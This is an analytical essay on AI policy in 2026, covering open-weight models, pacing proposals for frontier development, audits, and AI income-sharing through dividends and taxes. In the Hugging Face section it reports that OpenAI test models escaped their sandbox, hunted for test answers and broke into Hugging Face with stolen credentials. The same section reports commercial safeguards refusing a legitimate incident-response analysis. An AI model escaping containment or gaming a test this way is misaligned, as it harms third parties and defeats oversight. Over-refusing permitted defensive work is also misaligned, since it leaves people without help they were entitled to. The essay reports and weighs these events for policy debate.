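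Finally, the signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can read the code and find its faults. The comparison only partly works, because nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights and see what they do, as a programmer can with source code. Open weights do let researchers run experiments that a closed developer would never allow, which helps them look for a hidden loyalty. But researchers still lack the training data, which auditors needed in the experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite. Moonshot has not described that data, according to Nvidia (2026).

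### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July, Dario Amodei published a reply on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said the company had never asked for a ban.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build better AI than America has and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, whether or not Chinese companies also publish weights. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models, or that the models will themselves behave dangerously. He thinks open weights increase this second risk, but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because terrorists and criminals rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. This is a good argument against the ban, and no supporter of one seems to have answered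 it well.

Amodei proposes three other measures. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Controlling chips is possible because they are scarce physical objects, whereas anyone can copy software for almost nothing. But the controls might not work for long. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* mentions a report that China has begun mass-producing one kind of chipmaking machine.

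Chip controls also concentrate power, which may be why Amodei favours them. Most AI computing capacity is already in the United States, and the policy is meant to stop China from catching up. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sells its models to the American government, so Anthropic objects only to the wrong state having these abilities. It is reasonable to fear the Chinese government more, but Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against AI-assisted coups for democracies too, and keeping chips from China does not put those safeguards in place.

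His second measure is action against "industrial-scale" distillation. He and the signatories disagree less about this than their public quarrel suggested. The signatories defend distillation as an ordinary research method but accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a problem, and both sides want narrow legal remedies. Such remedies may be hard to find. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the best legal theory, but a contract does not bind someone who never agreed to it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have introduced a bill aimed at Chinese companies.

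Anthropic is awkwardly placed to make this complaint because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, as critics note in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. But even if this is hypocritical, it doesn't settle what the policy should be. A bigger problem with stopping distillation is that it is one of the cheap ways for lagging developers to catch up. Without it, the leading company would stay further ahead of everyone, including its American rivals if the rule also applied to them.

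### One test for open and closed models

Amodei's third measure is mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with smaller developers exempt. The same requirement would affect open and closed models very differently.

If testers find that a closed model can help with cyberattacks, its developer can add a classifier that blocks such requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on this, because users can leave the classifier out and retrain the model to ignore its rules. Testers would therefore have to assess what the model can do without its safeguards. Above some level of ability, open models would fail tests that equally capable closed models pass. That could be the right outcome if the ability is dangerous enough, but it would amount to a ban on the most capable open models unless developers learn to build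 safety into the weights. Amodei thinks this may be possible and cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on new training methods.

Testing in one country would also run into Amodei's own objection to a ban. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes letting models onto the American market only if they pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Keeping a model off that market wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading it from a server abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks agreement on biological weapons is possible because China would suffer from them too.

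### Who gains from each policy

None of the 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Several, such as Meta and Mistral, published the weights of their own models. Others, such as Replit and Perplexity, build products on other companies' models and want those models to be cheap. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, the former head of a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

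Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after the letter came out, although both mostly sell closed models. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories. Forlini thinks OpenAI may have been worried about officials deciding which models companies can offer, since the government had just delayed GPT-5.6. Signing also required little, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish weights and allows for keeping "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

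Anthropic makes its money from closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A ban on Chinese models would probably have helped it, so Amodei deserves some credit for opposing one. But all three of his own proposals would also help Anthropic. Chip controls and action on distillation would slow its cheapest competitors, and a large company can afford compliance costs that might put a small one out of business. Mishcon de Reya thinks the exemption for small developers does address the problem of compliance costs, but it does not want AI companies alone to set the threshold.

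Axios' source said leading AI developers or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic, so both accounts could be true.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The signatories believe defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Much of that summer's argument about computer security concerned a single incident, which both sides cited.

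On the day Moonshot announced K3, Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, and nobody had told the models to leave it or to break into Hugging Face. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with program packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and further flaws.

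Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring raised the alarm. Investigators first sent the log of more than 17,000 actions to commercial frontier models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

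Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models. The company was more restrained in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

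Such refusals are probably common. On one of Moonshot's in-house programming tests, 10% of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards. Moonshot is a competitor, but it gave the figure in a footnote explaining its scores and had little reason to invent it.

A developer could also solve the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of its model, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack. This only helps organisations that have applied in time and are willing to send the developer their most sensitive data. An open model avoids both difficulties. GLM-5.2 was good enough without being the best model in the world, because reading a log is easier than finding new flaws. The incident therefore supports having good open models, but it doesn't show that defenders need open access to the best hacking abilities.

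It is also poor evidence that closed models are safe, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed and run by their own developer, OpenAI. But the attack also supports Amodei's case. OpenAI had turned down the models' safeguards for a test. Once somebody publishes the weights of a model that capable, anyone with enough chips can turn its safeguards off, and the next victim may not have a team of AI engineers.

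An attacker generally needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. Defenders have an advantage too, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it, but their ability to use it depends on how fast they make repairs. Some open-source maintainers could not keep up with Anthropic's reports this spring, and a better model would not have helped them much if they lacked the time to check and install its fixes.

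This makes the delay between closed and open models valuable, because it gives the owners of important software about six months to find and fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit. With that much time, organisations with enough staff may well end up safer under wide access. Hospitals and town councils that rarely update their software could easily end up worse off, because they will face attackers with better tools while running the same software.

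### Biology is different

Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get, while the defence would take years even if it went well. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before doctors can give it to people one at a time. The Center for AI Safety likewise argues that AI could speed up work on a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

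The industry letter does not mention biology. Its argument that more defenders will find more flaws depends on being able to fix those flaws, and nobody can fix the human immune system the way they can fix software.

It is less clear whether AI can yet help an untrained person do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence than a written exam, because a model can answer questions about a procedure correctly and still fail to help a beginner carry it out. The result counts against the idea that anyone with a chatbot could already make a weapon.

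The result does not show that K3 is safe. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, about a year before K3. A trial of 153 people can also miss a moderate effect, especially if few of them succeed with or without help. Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist already has the manual skills and might gain more from a model that could plan the work and find mistakes in it.

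A later assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, by the research organisation SecureBio was also fairly reassuring, but less firm. It judged the risk from the model's help with known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", and the risk for novel weapons to be low but very uncertain. Anthropic can monitor how people use the model and block them, but nobody could do this for an open model with the same knowledge.

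If a developer holds back a harmless model while experts test it for six months, users get it six months late, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous one. For biology, this justifies testing a model without its safeguards before releasing it, even though the only large trial found no effect. It does not justify withholding the model's other abilities if the developer can leave out the dangerous knowledge. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to divide access by ability supports the same conclusion. Vaccine researchers would need special access, and somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

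### How many people can run K3

K3 is far too big for most people to run on their own computers, though supporters of open weights often write as if anyone who can download a model can use it. In the compressed form that Moonshot released, most of its 2.8 trillion weights take up half a byte each. The files total 1.56 terabytes, about as much as the working memory of a hundred ordinary laptops. K3 uses only 104 billion weights for each token, under 4% of the total, which saves a lot of calculation. But the next token may need different weights, so the computer has to keep them all ready.

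An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Twelve of them could barely hold K3's weights, leaving little memory for running the model. One user reported on Moonshot AI's download page that they ran K3 on sixteen H200s in two machines. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also be enough. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, sixteen H200s would cost $480,000, not including the rest of the machines, electricity and staff to maintain them.

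The user's machines could handle at least 54 requests at once and produced about 147 tokens a second in total. At Moonshot's prices, a full day's output would be worth about $190, so the chips would take about seven years to pay for themselves. The actual time would be shorter, because this estimate ignores what Moonshot charges for reading text, and a specialist would get more out of the same chips. Even so, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running K3 efficiently, and most people who want K3 will rent it. Organisations that run their own copy will be paying mainly for privacy and independence.

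| What someone wants | What it takes |
|---|---|
| To use K3 through Moonshot | $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million generated |
| A private copy that can handle about 50 requests at once | 16 H200 chips, or 8 newer B300s |
| Efficient service for many users | At least 64 chips |
| 10,000 agents working at once, at the speed the user measured | About 3,000 H200s |

Sharp and colleagues distinguish between having an agent, having a good one and having many. K3 helps most with the first. If Anthropic or the American government cuts someone off, she can find another company to run K3 for her, and no single host can shut her out as long as several in different countries offer it. K3 also performs well, although the newest closed models are still better.

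Access to K3's weights does very little to even out how many agents each side can run. If the translator with one agent and the law firm with ten thousand both switched to K3, she would be as badly outnumbered as before. The gap between a public body and an AI company is just as wide. Running continuously, the user's sixteen chips would produce about 19 million tokens in 36 hours, compared with the 31 million that Parekh reports for one research run at Anthropic.

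Downloadable weights mostly move power from a few AI companies to the thousands of universities, hospitals, businesses and governments that can afford a few machines or choose between hosts. This is a large change, and it gives a country some protection if the US government or a supplier turns against it. Individuals gain less, and they gain it through these organisations. To gain more, they would need a share of the computing capacity as well as the weights. The industry letter asked the government to provide more computing capacity, but only for start-ups and researchers.

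## Proposals to slow frontier development or place it in one project

On 28 July 2026, four days after the industry letter on open weights, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Whoever could set the pace of AI would have a new kind of control over it, and a badly designed limit could keep today's leaders ahead.

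### Tools first, and perhaps a slowdown later

The copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The list soon passed 1,200 signatories and included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to a tally that Mowshowitz reprints, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

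Most employees therefore did not sign, though a much larger share of senior researchers did. Signing was also hardly a revolt against Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories worry about automated AI research because of two problems that make each other worse. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors, and each generation may build the next faster than people could. The other is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, perhaps without showing it until it has more freedom. AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand control to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

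Suppose outside testers need two months to examine a new model. If a company produces a new generation every six months, they finish four months before the next one. If automated research cuts the interval to one month, the company will have built two more generations by the time the testers report on the first. Nobody has reached that point, but Anthropic estimates that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research in August.

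Asking for tools rather than a pause let people sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Dean Ball, who heads strategic planning at OpenAI, said he did not know whether one would be, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it. Asking for tools also addressed a practical problem, since a company that stops cannot check whether its rivals have stopped too. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every developer to pause training, and Lawfare cites the result as an example of how little such appeals achieve.

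Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement far too mild. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either a model breaking into another company or the end of humanity, and that security measures and oversight would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. That is probably right, but it means the signers agreed on preparing for a slowdown without necessarily agreeing on when one should start.

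### How long a slowdown could last

On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and to make it verifiable by third parties. They did not see it as a replacement for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

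Amodei published a plan on 12 September. Within nine hours, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had endorsed its general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and asked governments to help the companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.

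Amodei ranked possible agreements with China and other rivals by difficulty. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes four. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second would require tests before release, and the third would put a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The hardest would substantially restrict AI development overall. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

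Without such an agreement, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Judging by the lag of the best Chinese open-weight model, American companies lead by about three months, or somewhat more if their unreleased models are further ahead. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected even a slowdown of that length, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't (Axios).

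A three-month delay might still be useful. One person Mowshowitz quotes used to think delay was pointless, because stopping at GPT-2 for a year would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew, and now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome. His argument applies only if the companies let those researchers use the agents during the delay.

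It gives chip controls a second purpose. If the controls lengthen America's lead to a year, as Moonshot fears they might, American companies could spend that year on safety, but they could just as easily use it to get further ahead.

### A cartel or a safety limit

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful companies from one country decide how fast the technology should advance. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, likewise calls Amodei's fears convenient because they would crush his competition.

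Sacks's dare is an unfair test. A company that truly feared automated research might still refuse to stop alone, since less careful competitors would overtake it and the danger would remain. Gomez's objection is harder to answer because a company can be sincerely afraid and still write rules that suit it.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to advance more slowly than they would if they were competing, because customers then get less for their money. As evidence, they cite the executives' statements of 12 September and the employees' statement in July.

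That is weak evidence of a deal. Three executives had publicly endorsed an essay by a fourth, and Berkowitz noted the next day that the companies had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" meant. The plaintiffs' principle is more persuasive than their evidence. They object to private agreements replacing each company's own responsibility for safety. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption from competition law, so their complaint wouldn't apply to a limit that Congress imposed.

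Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate this way. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

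There is a case for some legal protection even if one does not trust the companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies could reduce the danger of catastrophe by testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of an investigation may deter them. Another article in Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that lets American companies share information about cyberattacks. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* found that most of the competition experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

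Separate rules for sharing safety findings and for agreeing on the pace of development would resolve much of this dispute. If OpenAI finds that a model has learned to hide its reasoning, telling Anthropic does not harm customers and may protect them. Antitrust guidance, or at most a narrow exemption, could cover such disclosures. An agreement on how quickly to improve products is what a cartel would want, so a public authority should make that decision.

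A limit set by a public authority could still protect the leading companies, depending on what it limits. Suppose the best company's model scores 100 on some test and a smaller rival's scores 90. If no company may go above 100 until certain safety problems are solved, the rival can catch up, and the leader can then no longer charge more for having a better model. If every company may gain at most five points a quarter, the rival stays behind as long as the leader uses its full allowance. Amodei's speed limit resembles the second rule. The rival might still do better under that rule than with no limit, if automated research would otherwise let the leader pull further ahead.

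| Design choice | Closer to a cartel | Closer to a public safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The leading companies, in private | A public body that also hears small developers, users and critics |
| What the rule restricts | How fast each company may improve | How capable any model may be before it passes given tests |
| Who checks | Auditors whom the companies choose and can dismiss | Inspectors whom they cannot dismiss and who can publish |
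| What companies may discuss | Prices, customers and release dates | Dangers, incidents and test results |
| How it ends | When the companies agree | On a fixed date, unless the public body renews it |

Hassabis had proposed something like the public body in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It would develop tests for AI risks and examine new models before their general release. Those checks would not be enough to enforce a limit on automated research, because the most important models may never be released. Inspectors would have to see what happens inside the companies, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Counting chips from outside would show a company's capacity for research but not how much it was doing.

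An international limit would need the same inspections in countries that distrust each other. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a report proposing that well-resourced developers in several countries pause together, provided each can verify what the others do. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers that degree of cooperation "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggests holding companies responsible for the risks they create and limiting their access to electricity and water, which a government could do without China's agreement. But a country that did so alone could again slow development only as far as its lead allowed.

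### One project for a country, or for the world

Another way to stop companies from racing is to have only one developer. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider merging the West's leading efforts, for example in a government programme like the Manhattan Project. They tentatively conclude that this would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They think its effects on racing and security are unclear.

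The best argument for a single project is that it could pause development. If its researchers found that a model was deceiving them, they could spend four months on the problem without losing customers to a rival. Five competing companies might all want to pause and still keep going. But merging them would end only the race within the West. It might also alarm China into trying harder, and an American government running its own project could be at least as determined to win as any company.

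A single project would make it easier to protect the weights from theft, because the state could guard one organisation more heavily than five and give fewer people access. It would also be a very attractive target, because a thief who got in could take everything. The Manhattan Project had military guards and strict secrecy, yet Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Governments could also give several companies much of the same protection, which weakens the security argument for merging them.

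The case for several projects is much better on the question of power. Most defences against an AI-assisted coup need someone outside the leading organisation to have AI good enough to see what that organisation is doing. A single project would remove those outsiders and put the best models close to a president who already commands an army. Its employees would also have nowhere else to do the same work if they resigned in protest. A legislature could appoint its own inspectors and divide command of the project, but it would have to do this before the project became more capable than everyone checking it.

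An international project would spread that control among states. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on its development elsewhere. Members would share the benefits fairly, and companies could still build AI systems for particular tasks. Of all these proposals, this one would do the most to reduce racing, because the consortium would have no competitors.

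The proposal's weakest point is whether states would agree to the ban, which Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside. In 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs. China would have similar reasons to distrust a consortium based on American chips and staff. A country could also sign the ban and continue development in secret. The more successful the consortium was at stopping other developers, the more a member would gain by stealing its work or taking over its management, and no outside developer could respond.

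Joint control by states would also do little by itself for ordinary people. A council of governments could decide who may use the consortium's models, and some of those governments might not want their own citizens to use them.

### Altman's warning

Three weeks before he endorsed Amodei's plan, Altman warned that fear of losing control of AI could lead to a few companies or people controlling it. He made the warning in an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, which Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Altman said he shared the fear that AI could escape human control, but he thought some people were so affected by it that they wanted to protect the world by giving up a lot of liberty. Wheatley takes this as a reference to Amodei.

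Altman runs one of the companies he was warning about, and OpenAI does not release the weights of its best models. He had also told reporters in July that AI development would need pacing. These positions are compatible if the pace applies to everyone and the public has a say in it, but he did not say who would decide. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, said more clearly that he wanted democratic decisions about the pace, and pointed out that the public cannot make them without knowing what companies are training and using internally.

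The June order that cut off every user of Fable 5 is an example of the mechanism Altman described. An emergency gives officials a reason to act quickly and in secret, and the people who lose access cannot easily judge whether the danger was as great as officials claimed.

People who accept some concentration argue that the risk of a disaster grows with the number of developers. Suppose each developer of a very dangerous model has a 2% chance of losing control of it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty. If a single failure could kill millions of people, the care taken by the other 49 developers might not prevent those deaths. The percentages are invented, and more developers might also mean more people to spot a problem and help contain it. But the argument is sound for any danger that one careless developer can release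 and nobody can undo.

The risk of irreversible harm justifies much less concentration than a single project would create. It supports licences and inspections for those who build or hold the few models that could do such harm. It gives no reason to restrict a tenant's use of an ordinary model to read her lease, and it has no bearing on who should receive the income from AI. It also doesn't settle how few developers there should be, because going from five to one lowers the chance of an accident but removes the last outsiders who could resist an abuse.

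### The White House Accord

President Trump first dismissed the September proposals, calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". But on 29 September, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only machines far cleverer than people, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

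Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Outside audits are a middle course between an unrestricted race and a single project. Several companies keep developing frontier models and competing with each other, while auditors see work that the public cannot. Each company can hire an auditor without agreeing with its rivals on how fast to improve its models, which avoids the main complaint in the subscribers' lawsuit.

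The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards arrive, so at first the auditors may have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate. Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a similar point about the evaluators Amodei had promised, saying the arrangement would remain "company-controlled" until the companies make their commitments fixed and public.

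What the auditors can publish will matter as much as what they can see. Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The gaps in METR's October assessment show how much redactions can matter.

Neither deadline limits the pace of automated research, and none of the six companies is Chinese. If auditors found that a company was doing research faster than it could check the results, the accord would give them no power to stop it. They could warn the company, and perhaps the public, and the government could then decide whether to act.

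The accord's voluntary terms may be less voluntary in practice. After the order against Fable 5, a company would have to consider how the Commerce Department might respond if it left. That pressure could keep companies honest about safety. However, the same administration had already threatened to blacklist Anthropic if it didn't accept the Pentagon's terms for military use. Anthropic refused, but a company that feared the government enough to obey its auditors might accept such terms in future.

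## Sharing the income from AI instead of the models

A country could leave frontier AI with a few inspected companies and pay everyone else part of what those companies earn. People could then benefit without having a model or a job, but only as long as the payments continued. Alaska has paid its residents a similar dividend from oil money since 1982.

### What Alaska pays

Oil brought Alaska a windfall of nearly $900 million, which legislators quickly spent. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's future royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money. Spending the principal would require another constitutional amendment, but politicians can spend the investment earnings. The fund is now worth $91.9 billion and sent $3.8 billion to the state in its latest financial year, according to Alaska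 News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a year, including children, can claim the same dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund. By law, the state should take 21% of the fund's income over the past five years and divide half of that amount equally among recipients, which comes to about half of an average year's income. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists this year's dividend as $1,200, including $200 to help with energy bills.

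Alaska's dividend has reduced poverty without noticeably reducing employment. Berman (2024) estimates in *A rising tide that lifts all boats* that it lowered the number of Alaskans below the poverty line by 20% to 40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, the poverty rate fell from 28% to less than 22%. Inequality fell only slightly, by 0.02 on the Gini coefficient, because rich people receive the dividend too.

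To measure how the payments affected work, Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Studies of lottery winners had suggested that employment would fall by about 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think recipients' spending created enough local jobs to offset that fall. They can't tell whether the extra part-timers had cut their hours or had not worked before. The average family received only about $3,900 a year, so the study provides little evidence about how a payment large enough to live on would affect work.

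### The cut of 2016

In May 2016, Alaska's legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, following the formula. The state was short of money after oil prices fell, and in June Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that amount. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters vote but did not try. Each Alaskan received $1,022.

One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula made the payment automatic. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids setting state revenue aside for a particular purpose, and the judges held that the 1976 amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund. The dividend must therefore "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

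Alaska's dividend has competed badly with other state spending. Governor Mike Dunleavy, who won office in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, proposed about $3,900 per person for 2025. Lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend ever after inflation, as KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports. They rejected Dunleavy's proposal because it would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the state's education and health departments combined. But a cut of $2,900 per person takes the same amount from a cleaner as from a surgeon, which is a larger share of the cleaner's income. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting the dividend to pay for government hurts poorer and middle-income families for this reason.

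Receiving the dividend gave Alaskans no power to keep it, because they had nothing to withhold when the state cut it. Any power they have over it comes from voting. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The principal has been much safer than the dividend because Alaska's voters protected it in the constitution and left the dividend to ordinary politics. That difference matters for the design of an AI dividend.

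### Taxing tokens

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI models. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a 10% rate, under which an AI company would owe the government $0.10 for every $1 of tokens it sold. The cloud company running the model would count the tokens and report the tax due.

AI companies would have a reason to under-report. The cloud company would first try to verify the count without seeing inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so for now the tax would depend on audits, the most intrusive of the three.

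The tax's big advantage is that the company owes it where the customer is, so Argentina could collect it without having an AI company of its own. But a firm running Kimi K3 on its own machines buys no tokens, so it would pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues suggest closing this gap by registering and monitoring advanced chips, which would mean watching the people who chose open weights for privacy.

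Two features of the tax would limit its revenue. It would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A law firm that replaced its paralegals with AI agents would presumably owe nothing on their work, although the loss of tax on wages is one of the main reasons for the proposal. Revenue would also fall with prices. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a more efficient model does less computation for the same answer. A fixed charge per token would avoid that loss of revenue, but they describe a percentage of the price. At Epoch AI's average rate of price decline, work that raised $100 in tax one year would raise less than $8 the next, so use would have to grow 13-fold to keep revenue steady.

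The tax would also make AI more expensive for the people who can least afford it. A government that wanted everyone to use AI would have to spend some of the revenue to offset the increase.

### Taxing capital

A progressive tax on capital would take a larger percentage from larger fortunes, whatever they were invested in. National tax offices would collect it, but they would need an international agreement to stop people from moving their money abroad.

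Trammell and Patel expect capital to become even harder to tax under full automation, partly because higher returns would let investors shift it between countries faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and the first raises its tax. If he earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the second, it takes about a decade for the second to have twice as much of his capital as the first. If automation raises returns to 100% a year, it takes one year. Factories that need no skilled workers could also operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

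Land is the easiest thing to tax because its owners cannot move it abroad. But all natural resources together account for only about 5% of the world's income, which limits how much a land tax could raise.

Albrecht has a different objection, that taxing investment returns discourages saving even if governments agree not to undercut each other's tax rates. People save only if the return is worth the wait. If they want 4% after tax and the tax takes half, an investment has to earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned 6%. Workers then have less equipment and earn less.

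This argument is serious while machines make workers more productive, as they still do in most jobs. It would weaken in Restrepo's limit, where a worker's pay no longer depends on how many computers there are, although the tax would still slow growth. A heavy capital tax would therefore hurt wages most if it came early, but by the time it would hurt them less, owners of capital might be rich enough to block it.

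Trammell and Patel would also use the tax to spread capital itself, for example by taxing large inheritances and giving every child a sum at birth. They think sharing only the income would leave power with the owners.

### A fund that owns shares

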